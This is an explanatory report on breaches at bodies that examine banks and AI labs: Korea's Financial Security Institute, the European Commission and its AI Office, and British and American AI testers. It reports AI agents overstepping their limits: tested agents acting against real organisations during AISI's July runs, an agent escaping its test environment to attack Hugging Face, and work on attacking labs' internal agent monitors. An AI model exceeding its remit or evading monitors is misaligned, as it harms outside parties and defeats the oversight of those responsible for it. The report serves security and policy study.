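The delay also left reports waiting elsewhere. Hummingbird, one of the companies that submit reports for financial institutions, said on 25 November that it was holding its undelivered batches safely in a queue. Such a backlog leaves secrets at a supplier, and it grows for as long as the regulator's systems are down. If an examiner of AI labs shut its upload site after a break-in, sensitive files would similarly build up at the labs or at whatever file-sharing service they used in the meantime.

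FinCEN may also find it unusually hard to warn the people affected. Cato points out that the law forbids telling someone that a suspicious activity report names them, so a notice of the theft would reveal that the report exists. FinCEN could tell the bank that filed the report, which could then watch the account more closely, but the customer would normally not know that a stranger had their name, address and account number. Security assessors outside government face a milder version of this problem, because a warning to one client can disclose another client's weakness. The 2026 breach of South Korea's Financial Security Institute raised this issue.

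## The breach of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, 2026

Two weeks before FinCEN posted its alert, South Korea's Financial Security Institute found that an intruder had taken files that financial firms had submitted to it. The institute tests banks' defenses, runs a red team against them and helps investigate break-ins, much of which outside evaluators are starting to do for AI labs. It says the stolen files don't describe anyone's defenses. That may well be true, but so far no public evidence independently confirms it.

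### What the institute holds

The institute works with the Financial Services Commission (FSC), which sets policy and oversees the institute, and the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms. The institute monitors network traffic in real time and circulates warnings about threats, according to The Korea Times' editorial *Cybersecurity double standards must end* (2026). It also carries out the yearly vulnerability assessments that Korean law requires of its member firms. In 2026 it was assessing 178 firms against 869 checks, according to ZDNet Korea's *"금융기관 취약점 평가 869개로 확대"...금보원, 정보공유 세미나* (2026).

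The red team's records are probably the most dangerous thing it has. At a 2025 conference, a team member described getting into financial firms through their access-control products, which restrict the servers each employee can reach. From there the team could take data from mail servers and customer centers, according to ZDNet Korea's *금융회사 모의해킹해보니..."접근제어솔루션·그룹웨어 등 구멍"* (2025). The speaker did not name the firms, but the institute's records presumably identify them.

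The intruder got into a different system, which supports what the institute calls continuous assessment. Firms use the system to check how well they protect customers' credit information and to upload supporting material. FSS staff log in to it to see the results.

### An investigator in the middle of a wave

Attackers had been breaking into Korean financial firms since the end of September. By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 incidents and the loss of about 473,000 records (Do, 2026, *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*). The attackers mostly probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents rather than the banks' core networks (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). On a server they were thought to have used, investigators found traces of ARTEX AI, a Chinese-language program that looks for weaknesses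 and tries to exploit them by itself. Anyone can download it, so its language is weak evidence of who was using it.

The institute was part of the response. Its officials attended the FSC's emergency meeting on 2 October, where the FSC told firms to look for any route to internal information that skipped authentication, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review*. Regulators then reported deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms they had reviewed. Weak authentication and authorization on externally reachable systems was among the common ones, according to The Korea Times' *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (2026). (Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization decides what that user may open.)

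On 5 November the FSC's chairman held a meeting at one of the institute's offices and announced checks on about 580 firms. The checks would include neglected systems at the edges of their networks. If a firm's self-check looked poor, the institute and the FSS would send inspectors. Four days later the institute found an intruder in one of its own externally reachable systems.

### How the intruder got a supervisor's view

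The institute confirmed the leak at about 3 p.m. on 9 November, shut off access to the system, and reported the incident to the FSC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to the Segye Ilbo's *금융보안원 뚫은 해커, 금감원 수준의 '접근 권한' 탈취해 자료 탈취* ("Hacker who breached Financial Security Institute seized FSS-level access"). The institute said that the intruder had exploited a flaw in the system to obtain the same viewing rights as the FSS, and that nobody had stolen an account the FSS used.

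Other reports describe impersonation. Jeon (2026), in *금융보안원, 해킹 공개 이틀 만에 '보안행사'…업계 '사이버 팬데믹' 우려*, says the hacker created a fake account with FSS authority, and that inspectors were looking for weaknesses in how the institute approves accounts. An institute official denied that the hacker had got in by posing as the FSS. The two versions may describe the same event, since an intruder could use a software flaw to create an account that the system then treats as the FSS's. But in the impersonation version a person may have wrongly approved the account, whereas a software flaw would have let the hacker create it without anyone's approval.

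The institute has not published the flaw. In a common flaw of this general type, a sign-up form sends the server the applicant's name, employer and role, and the server is supposed to hold the request until someone approves the role. If the server simply stores whatever role it receives, an applicant can edit the request to say "supervisor" and immediately get a supervisor's account. Phoning the FSS to confirm each new account would stop a con artist who has to get past a clerk, but not an attacker whose request the clerk never sees. To prevent this, the server has to check every request against a list of roles that applicants can't edit.

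Posing as a regulator also works well on people, because firms are used to answering regulators quickly and don't want to seem obstructive. An examiner's staff may feel the same about the authority that oversees them. If a caller says he is from the FSS and can't log in before a hearing, the person who answers has a strong reason to help.

### Why this login was worth more than a bank's

A firm's account on the system is meant to open only that firm's submissions, whereas the FSS could see those of many firms. The institute estimates that the intruder took files belonging to 48 firms. Someone using stolen firm accounts would have needed 48 of them, from companies with different staff and security habits.

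A supervisor's account is also harder to monitor. Software can raise an alarm when a bank's account requests another bank's file, since that should never happen, but a supervisor's account routinely requests files on many banks. The institute would have needed a subtler signal, such as an unusual number of downloads or an official who appeared to be working from dozens of places at once.

An administrator's account is more powerful than a supervisor's, since it can usually change records and create other accounts, but an examiner can restrict administrators to a few machines in its own building. A supervisor works for another organization and logs in from outside, and the examiner may not hear for months that he has changed jobs. (The OCC's service account could also open many people's mail, but it belonged to a program.) For an intruder who only wants to read, a login that works from outside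 and opens everyone's files is about the most useful thing to steal from an examiner. An assessor of AI labs would create such a login if a ministry asked to read all its reports online.

The role could be narrower. If an official is reviewing four banks this month, the system could open only those banks' files to him and close them when he finishes. An intruder who took over his account would then reach four firms instead of 48. The FSS might miss weaknesses that a supervisor could notice by looking across the whole sector but that no single firm's file shows. It could recover part of that ability by asking the institute to run the comparison and send only the result.

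### What leaked

The institute's count, as given by Kim, in *금융위원회, '해킹' 피해 금융보안원에 '근본적 쇄신' 주문*, has three parts:

| Material | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Administrative forms, such as sample consent forms for the use of credit information | 200 |
| Items of personal data in those forms, such as names and birth dates | 300 |
| Records of the system's users, with partly hidden names and phone numbers, and email addresses | 350 |

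Press reports put the total at about 130 files from the 48 firms, fewer than three per firm, though one file can evidently contain several forms. Perhaps the institute interrupted the intruder early, or the intruder took a sample and found it of little interest. Inspectors were still trying to determine when the intrusion began.

According to the Korea Times' editorial, the people named in the forms were bank employees. If the forms were samples, they didn't need to name real people, just as the SEC's test filings didn't need real earnings.

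The list of users may be the most useful part to a spy, even with the names partly hidden. The users are presumably the people who handle each firm's security paperwork, and after 10 November they were all expecting to hear from the institute. An email that appeared to come from the institute or the FSS and asked them to upload their files again at a new address would have looked natural, though no one has reported such an email.

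### The statement about diagrams and vulnerabilities

Officials first said that information on firms' security status might have leaked, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026). The institute later said that the system held no customer transaction data or critical security documents, such as vulnerability results or system diagrams, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức's *Viện An ninh tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng* (2026).

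The institute says the sensitive documents were never in the system, which an inspector can test by looking at what is there, even if the logs are poor. That makes its reassurance better than CISA's, which depended on an old portal's patchy records.

That statement describes the system's purpose, but the files could contain something else. Firms were uploading material to support their answers about how they protect data, and an upload box accepts whatever someone attaches. A conscientious employee at one bank might well have added a screenshot of a firewall's settings. Someone has to open the files to rule this out. There are only 130 of them, compared with the 150,000 emails the OCC had to read, so this would take perhaps a day.

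No outside body has publicly confirmed the statement. The FSC and the FSS began an emergency inspection on 11 November, which covered the extent of the leak among other things, but they have not published their findings. Neither is fully independent. The FSC oversees the institute, and the FSS used the system that the intruder entered, so it might prefer that the institute take all the blame. The 48 firms could confirm or refute much of the statement themselves, since each should know what it uploaded.

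### A precaution dropped for convenience

In 2022, FSC auditors warned the institute that employees of firms using this system were opening assessment material on vulnerable machines, such as computers connected to the internet, according to Min's report for the Korean broadcaster SBS, *금융보안원 뚫린 이유…"불편하다고 제한 풀어"* ("Why the Financial Security Institute was breached: 'Inconvenient, so it lifted the limits'"). The institute replied that it had fixed the problem by allowing access only from internet addresses that firms had registered in advance.

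The institute later dropped the restriction. By November 2026 anyone could connect without registering, even from an address that changed with each session. The intruder used about 200 addresses, or more than 100 according to the Segye Ilbo. An institute official told SBS that many people at the firms had wanted the old arrangement back. Kwak Jin, a security professor at Ajou University, said that such open access makes it harder to spot odd behavior early and to trace an intruder afterward.

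The institute said nobody could be certain that fixed addresses would have prevented the breach. Attackers had already broken into dozens of financial firms and might indeed have connected through one of them. But they would have had to take that extra step, and the institute would have known from the address which firm to call. According to an official, it was the firms that found registration a nuisance. The institute could have relaxed the rule for them and kept it for the FSS, whose accounts could open everyone's files and whose officials presumably work from a few known networks.

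In a later warning, auditors told the institute in 2025 to fix weaknesses in its websites and tidy up user accounts and access rights, according to Lee (2026), in *금융위, 금융보안원 특정감사 돌입…금융권 해킹 후속 조치 주목*. The next audit was to check whether it had done so.

### Inspection, audit and police inquiry

The institute's president, Park Sang-won, apologized on 12 November at the annual financial security conference that the institute co-hosts. The day before, the organizers had canceled the morning session for chief executives. On 16 November the FSC's vice chairman, Shin Jin-chang, visited the institute with a senior FSS official and told it to overhaul its organization, working methods and computer systems.

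The FSC was due to begin a special audit the same day, with outside experts. Lee lists the likely subjects as how the fake account got in, what it could open, and whether the institute's systems could detect abnormal logins. The institute also asked the police to trace the addresses, and the Seoul police's cyber investigation unit took the case. No audit result or arrest appears to have been made public. The authorities have not said who the intruder was, whether the same people were behind the attacks on the firms, or that any state was involved. Another attack came around 27 November, when someone planted malicious code in the Korea Exchange's disclosure site and took the details of 138 people, according to The Korea Times' *KRX disclosure platform infected with malicious code, leaks info of 138 people* (2026).

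The Korea Times editorial, published two days after the discovery, complained that public bodies go unpunished for breaches while companies pay heavily, citing fines of 630 billion won for the retailer Coupang and 135 billion won for SK Telecom. It was then too early to know what penalty the institute would face. The way fines are calculated may matter more than leniency, because Korea's privacy regulator sets them as a share of revenue, and an examiner's revenue is tiny next to that of the firms whose secrets it holds.

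The FSC's response to the wave will give examiners more information about firms' weaknesses. It plans to require large firms to have their systems tested for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once, include every external connection related to electronic finance, and give the results to the authorities. It is also upgrading a shared monitoring system through which large firms will report the attacks they detect and the flaws that attackers used. A trial of the upgraded system was due in December, a month after the break-in.

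## The European Commission as a holder of AI labs' security answers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained legal power over AI labs in August 2026 and asked them about their security that month. In October it found intruders in its own networks, seven months after thieves had copied data from one of its cloud accounts. No public report says that anyone reached the labs' files, though for the October intrusion this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Commission's position is similar to that of South Korea's regulators, who plan to collect more information about banks' weaknesses soon after an intruder stole from the institute that tests those banks.

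### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

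Under Article 91 of the Act, the AI Office can demand the documentation that developers have to keep, plus any other information it needs to check that they comply. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines, according to a lawyers' summary on Mondaq (2026). A company that ignores a request, or answers it incorrectly or incompletely, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

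Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies. The Office can ask for access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, who would then hold some of the same information. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

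A lab that gives the AI Office vague answers, as a wary bank might have given the OCC, risks a fine of 3 percent of its turnover. Its lawyers will therefore push for complete answers, which would also be more useful to a thief.

### What the labs report about their defenses

Labs also send the AI Office security information without being asked. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code's chapter on the most advanced models, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers. The AI Office could therefore hold accounts of the defenses of nearly every leading lab that sells in Europe, much as EMA held files on four leading vaccines.

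A company that signs must set a "Security Goal," a statement of which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors," which leaves the company to decide whether it expects the best state-backed hackers. Before it puts a model on the market, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report, which includes:

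- the Security Goal
- all the security measures in place, how they meet the goal, and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's report on model weights
- the reasons for any departure from the measures that the Code lists
- new or substantially changed security measures planned for the next versions of the model
- available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow

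The Code lists detailed measures for protecting weights. A signatory keeps a registry of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, and its systems raise an alert if someone copies them to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts stored weights, keeps the keys in a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the weights only into temporary memory. Where appropriate, it uses processors that shield data while processing it. It reviews at least every six months which people and programs can access the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave through the software that uses the weights, and checks the background of staff who could read or change them.

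Since this list is public, a spy learns little from confirmation that a lab follows it, and the Code doesn't require a lab to send in the registry itself. A spy learns much more from where a lab departs from the list. Suppose the fictional lab Tarnfield signs the Code and reports that it follows every measure except one. The machines in its second data center can't shield weights during use until new chips arrive in the summer. Tarnfield justifies the gap by explaining that only eleven people can log in there. A regulator needs all of this to judge whether the gap is acceptable, but a thief who read the same paragraph would learn which building to target, how long the weakness will last, and how few people have access.

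Signatories must send the report unredacted unless a national security law that applies to them requires redactions. They can use a public link or a "sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office," a phrase the Code doesn't define. They must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and attach a log of what changed and why. If the AI Office keeps every version, it will hold a history of each lab's fixes. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, within five days and later supply an analysis of the causes.

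### The Commission's own duties

The Code refers to Article 78 of the AI Act for how the AI Office must treat the information it receives. Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep that information confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. They must protect it with "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose.

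These duties are stronger than the rules for American chemical plants' files, which required only "reasonable steps" to protect electronic data and lapsed with the program. But Article 78 doesn't say what counts as adequate, and it doesn't require the Commission to follow RAND's rule that a supplier should match the lab's own security, or to tell a lab that its files have leaked. The duty to delete is also loose, since an official comparing this year's Model Report with last year's can fairly say that she still needs both.

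The Commission has said little in public about how it would meet these duties. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement. The Commission had not decided who would use OpenAI's model, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, mentioned the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the Commission's digital department as candidates. A Politico reporter asked whether the Commission was preparing safeguards, since the access could end up in the wrong hands. Regnier replied only that it would take the necessary security precautions where needed.

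The answer was thin, but a spokesman has good reasons not to describe defenses at a press conference, and nobody had yet settled what kind of access the Commission would get. If officials query a model over the internet, someone who steals their login can misuse the model until the lab cuts off access, but doesn't get the weights. A copy of the model on the Commission's own machines would be a much more valuable target because it would include the weights. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments to examine advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It gave no details of how they would work.

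### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used Article 91 within a month of getting the power. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests.

Published accounts differ on when the requests went out. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's own statements support the earlier date. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.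 The article was published on 26 August, which rules out the 29th, a Saturday. The later date may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests that weekend.

It is less clear which companies had to answer questions about security. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies about copyright and the safety and security of models. The Commission did not name them. Mondaq describes the 30 or so as companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and treats the security questions as a separate set. Mätzler writes that providers of models with "systemic risk," the Act's term for the most advanced ones, received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include protecting the model and its physical infrastructure. Virkkunen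 reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models were among those contacted.

Together, these accounts suggest that most of the 30 companies had to answer only about copyright and documentation, while a handful of leading labs also had to explain their security. An October report on the Swiss site cash.ch names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Both are obvious candidates for the security questions, but the Commission doesn't seem to have published a list.

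According to Mondaq, the security questions covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, as well as outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Answers about physical and human risks would describe buildings and staff, which are slower to change than software. The AI Office has been checking since August whether companies keep adequate control of their large models, cash.ch reports. The Commission has not publicly described the replies or its conclusions, so outsiders can't tell how detailed the replies are. The replies had probably begun to arrive by the second half of October, when the Commission's security staff found the intruders.

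### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

The thieves in March 2026 got in through Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Developers often run such a scanner automatically whenever they change their software. The system that runs it may also hold the keys to the cloud accounts where the finished software goes, so a malicious version of the scanner could steal them. That month, attackers known as TeamPCP distributed a malicious version of Trivy, and the Commission installed it through its normal update channels, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. CERT-EU has "high confidence" in this explanation, partly because the Commission was using the malicious version on the day the intrusion began.

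That day, 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. The key also gave them management rights over other Commission accounts there. They used TruffleHog, a common tool, to search for more keys. They then created a new key for an existing user, which made their activity harder to spot, and began exploring.

On 24 March the Commission's security team received alerts about odd use of Amazon's interfaces, a possibly compromised account and unusually heavy network traffic. The next day it disabled the access keys and told CERT-EU. It disclosed the breach publicly on 27 March. On 28 March ShinyHunters, a group that extorts companies by threatening to publish their data, posted the stolen files online, 340 gigabytes in total (91.7 gigabytes compressed).

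The account was part of the system that hosts public websites on europa.eu. The stolen data related to websites of up to 71 of the system's clients, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. It included names, usernames, email addresses and 51,992 files of outgoing email. Most of the emails were automatic notices with little in them, but some were replies to messages from the public and may repeat what the person wrote. From 31 March the Commission met the affected clients it had identified to tell them what had happened.

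The method resembles that of the SolarWinds campaign, but the motive looks different. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) reports that Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 cloud environments affected by the Trivy campaign by early April, so the Commission was probably one of many victims rather than a chosen target. The stolen data was also posted nine days after the break-in, and spies rarely publish what they steal so soon.

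CERT-EU's main advice is to give automated systems keys with the fewest possible rights and to specify the exact version of each tool by its hash. Developers usually refer to a version by a label, which an attacker who controls the project can attach to different code. A hash doesn't protect someone who picks a version that is already malicious, but it prevents an attacker from later replacing a safe version with malicious code.

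### October 2026: an AI tool inside the Commission's networks

The second intrusion lasted longer and was closer to the Commission's daily work. The Commission detected it on 22 October and confirmed it on 26 October, but said nothing publicly until Politico reported it on 19 November. Regnier then called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that used a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*. He didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified it as ARTEX, the automated hacking program whose traces Korean investigators found during that autumn's attacks on financial firms.

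ARTEX, which runs on commercial AI models, was released as open-source software in July 2026 (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Its original site disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies are still available. The FBI warned in November that both criminals and states were using it, and that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. According to Help Net Security, CERT-EU warned in early November that attackers had very probably used ARTEX on EU institutions, but the warning didn't confirm any attack on the Commission.

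The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Martin writes that systems for payroll, leave, medical reimbursements and translation were disrupted for more than ten days. On 19 November, Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole."

Four days later he confirmed that intruders had taken names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a site that offers courses on EU policy to outsiders, according to Associated Press' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026). The leak did not concern staff, and the Commission didn't know how many people were affected. The unit responsible for the users' data belongs to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, not to the AI Office, according to flash.gr's *Η Κομισιόν επιβεβαιώνει την επίθεση στην EU Academy* (2026).

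The Commission posted a warning on the site but didn't email users. Regnier called this transparent, but The Register pointed out that a website notice does little for people told to stay off the site until January, according to IT Masters Mag's *Comisión Europea confirma ciberataque asistido por AI* (2026). According to another notice, the shutdown began on 11 November, 12 days before the Commission warned users of the leak. Regnier did not say whether the shutdown was connected with the attack.

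By 3 December the Commission had only partly restored its staff applications, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. It had not named the attacker. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reported in November that the Commission suspected a group backed by China. A fuller account of the same story on the Greek site Enikos cites two sources, who based the suspicion on the attack's sophistication and its use of ARTEX, a tool of Chinese origin.

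Neither reason is strong. ARTEX is as weak a clue here as it was in Korea. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne told Martin that such tools let attackers work faster and with less skill, so an attack's apparent sophistication is now weaker evidence of who is behind it. The suspicion has some support, though, since Microsoft and CrowdStrike have both linked Chinese groups to espionage campaigns that used ARTEX.

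Virkkunen and the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, told staff to expect more interruptions while the Commission installed updates, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*. ENISA and CERT-EU had spent recent months using AI to search EU systems for weaknesses.

### Whether the labs' files were within reach

The March theft probably did not expose the labs' confidential documents. The thieves copied data belonging to public websites, where there is no reason to store a confidential Model Report. They then published what they had, so anyone could search it for labs' documents, and nobody has reported finding any. The answers to the August requests did not yet exist at the time of the theft.

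The key's rights over other Commission accounts are worrying, but CERT-EU found no sign that the thieves had used them. If investigators could consult Amazon's records of account activity, which are more complete than those of an aging portal, this is better evidence than CISA had about its chemical portal. Still, the alerts in March came partly from a surge in traffic. A Model Report might take up 5 megabytes, about 1/18,000 of the compressed haul, so a thief who wanted only that would not have caused a surge.

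The October intrusion is harder to dismiss. The intruders were in the Commission's internal networks, probably after the labs' answers had started to arrive, and a month later Regnier would not say whether they were still there. He also declined to say which services they had targeted, so it means very little that he didn't mention the AI Office. His assurance about staff data was true as far as anyone knows, but it didn't cover companies' files or the EU Academy leak that he confirmed four days later.

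The best argument that the files are safe is the Commission's threat assessment. According to Enikos, it concluded that the attackers wanted to see how far into the network they could get and weren't after particular systems or people, which would have called for a less visible attack. If so, they weren't looking for labs' secrets. But they may have learned where information is kept, and could come back for it. The assessment also implies that a spy who wanted the labs' answers would have been less visible, so the Commission can't tell from this attack whether a quieter one succeeded.

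The risk to the files depends largely on where the AI Office keeps them, which the Commission hasn't made public. If they sit in a separate system with its own logins, intruders in the payroll software would have had to break in a second time. If officials work on them in the same email and document software as everyone else, the separation is weaker, as the OCC found. Commission staff share many systems. When network maintenance went wrong on 3 December, Outlook and SharePoint, the Commission's email and document-sharing software, had problems, and thousands of people couldn't work. The Commission said the outage had nothing to do with the attack. The AI Office is also small. The experts who wrote the Code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. A smaller unit probably can't spare the two dozen security staff that RAND suggests for SL3, so it must rely largely on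 the Commission's shared defenses.

Some of the AI Office's most sensitive records may come through its complaint tool, its whistleblower tool and its reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, all of which it has launched, according to Mätzler. A whistleblower's message can identify an unhappy employee with inside knowledge of a lab, the person a foreign recruiter most wants to meet. The message could also embarrass the lab if someone published it, whether intact or altered as EMA's emails were. Both intrusions took data from systems of the same kind as websites and upload forms, so the whistleblower tool deserves at least as much protection as the Model Reports.

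In March the Commission met with the clients whose websites were affected, and it could likewise tell each lab in confidence whether its files were on a system the October intruders reached. Regnier argued that defensive measures work only if they stay out of public view, which is reasonable while intruders may still be reading the news but doesn't apply to a private message. A lab that heard nothing would have to guess whether to pay to change everything its Model Report describes. Neither the Commission nor the labs have said that it has told them.

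## Evaluators and auditors of AI labs in Britain and the United States

Unlike the European Commission, which can fine a lab that won't describe its security, British and American examiners mostly depend on the labs' consent. Most of them study the labs' models rather than their defenses. A tester usually sends questions to a model running on the lab's computers, so it doesn't need to have a copy of the weights or know who guards them. A spy who stole such a tester's files would learn less about how to steal weights than one who read a lab's answers to the Commission. But some testers also see parts of a lab's internal defenses, and labs have begun to let outsiders work inside the company.

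### What the examiners receive

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies, and £360 million of public money, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The major labs give it advanced models under voluntary agreements, The Standard reports. AISI tells the labs what weaknesses it finds and works with Britain's national security agencies on the threats.

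In September 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it "non-public tooling and safeguard details." Those safeguards stop a model from helping its users do harm, rather than protecting its weights from theft. A July 2026 post listed on the AISI blog is more closely related to a lab's own security. It is about attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch for misbehavior by AI agents working inside the lab. An intruder who controlled one of those agents would want to know what the monitors miss. AISI does not appear to have said whether it also knows how any lab stores its weights.

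Access to a model can be worth stealing even if the thief learns nothing about the lab. AISI is allowed to test models with the filters against hacking switched off, so a spy who stole one of its logins could use an unfiltered model, which ordinary customers can't buy, until the lab canceled the login. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity authority, cautioned that this doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

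The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It also tests models before release, and its evaluations are voluntary, as Cybersecurity Dive notes. In June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept evaluating models internally. An unpublished assessment gives spies less to read, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much CAISI holds or how well it protects it. (CAISI may since have been renamed, because an October post by AISI refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.")

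Labs give AISI access voluntarily and can withdraw it quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico's sources as saying that in September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from every organization outside the US. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. The official reason for the request was that the companies are American, and nobody seems to have complained about AISI's security. A leak from AISI would give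 the labs a much better reason to stop sharing, and AISI has no legal power like the OCC's to demand access.

The nonprofit METR tests unreleased models and uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from them. It also works out of a shared research center that hosts some lab staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with lab employees. NPR treats these as conflicts of interest, but they also matter for secrecy. RAND recommends that at SL4 a lab's staff discuss weight security only in secure locations, and a shared research center is probably not one.

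Anthropic went furthest in mid-September, when it announced that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is interested in a similar arrangement. Embedding should improve inspections, because evaluators can read internal messages, ask engineers follow-up questions and notice what a lab left out. But each evaluator is also another insider with a login, employed by a different company. Accenture has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

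Neither Anthropic nor Accenture appears to have said whether the evaluators will examine weight security or where they will keep their notes. The location of the notes may matter more. A break-in at Accenture would yield little besides the evaluators' names if they write everything on Anthropic's machines and leave it there. If they draft reports on Accenture's systems, the findings would be on a network that Anthropic doesn't control.

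### AISI's July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing went beyond their task and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), this happened in 10 of 122 runs and involved 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and found no evidence of resulting harm. The incident was not espionage, since nobody broke into AISI and none of the agents tried to attack its systems or escape the test environment.

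The incident provides some evidence about how AISI detects security problems. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, stopped every run within an hour and briefed the NCSC the same day. That was a fast response, but the activity had begun on 25 July. General monitoring caught it, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch an evaluation as it ran. The traffic that raised the alarm went through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, which made it more conspicuous than a short report emailed out by an intruder would have been.

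The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three promised changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

AISI had used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations but left internet access open in its cyber tests so that agents could use the tools a real attacker would have. It now controls access more tightly in those tests too, and in August it said that staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This change would hinder a spy most, because an intruder on a test machine that can reach only a short list of addresses has trouble sending anything out. The IRS's isolated server kept the Orion implant from contacting its makers in the same way.

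AISI said in August that it was building monitoring that could flag or block an agent's out-of-scope actions as they happened. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had already said in *NCSC statement in response to recent incidents resulting from frontier AI evaluations* that detecting an incident afterward "will not be enough." Such monitoring covers agents, so it probably wouldn't detect someone using a stolen staff login to open reports on another system.

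AISI's planned changes to test design have little to do with theft. Some instructions had wrongly led an agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, so AISI promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. It also said that tests should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

NCSC staff supported the work, an advantage few private testers have. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and knows a good deal about how foreign intelligence services break into networks. AISI's public account doesn't describe what the NCSC staff did, or whether they also examined where AISI stores what the labs tell it.

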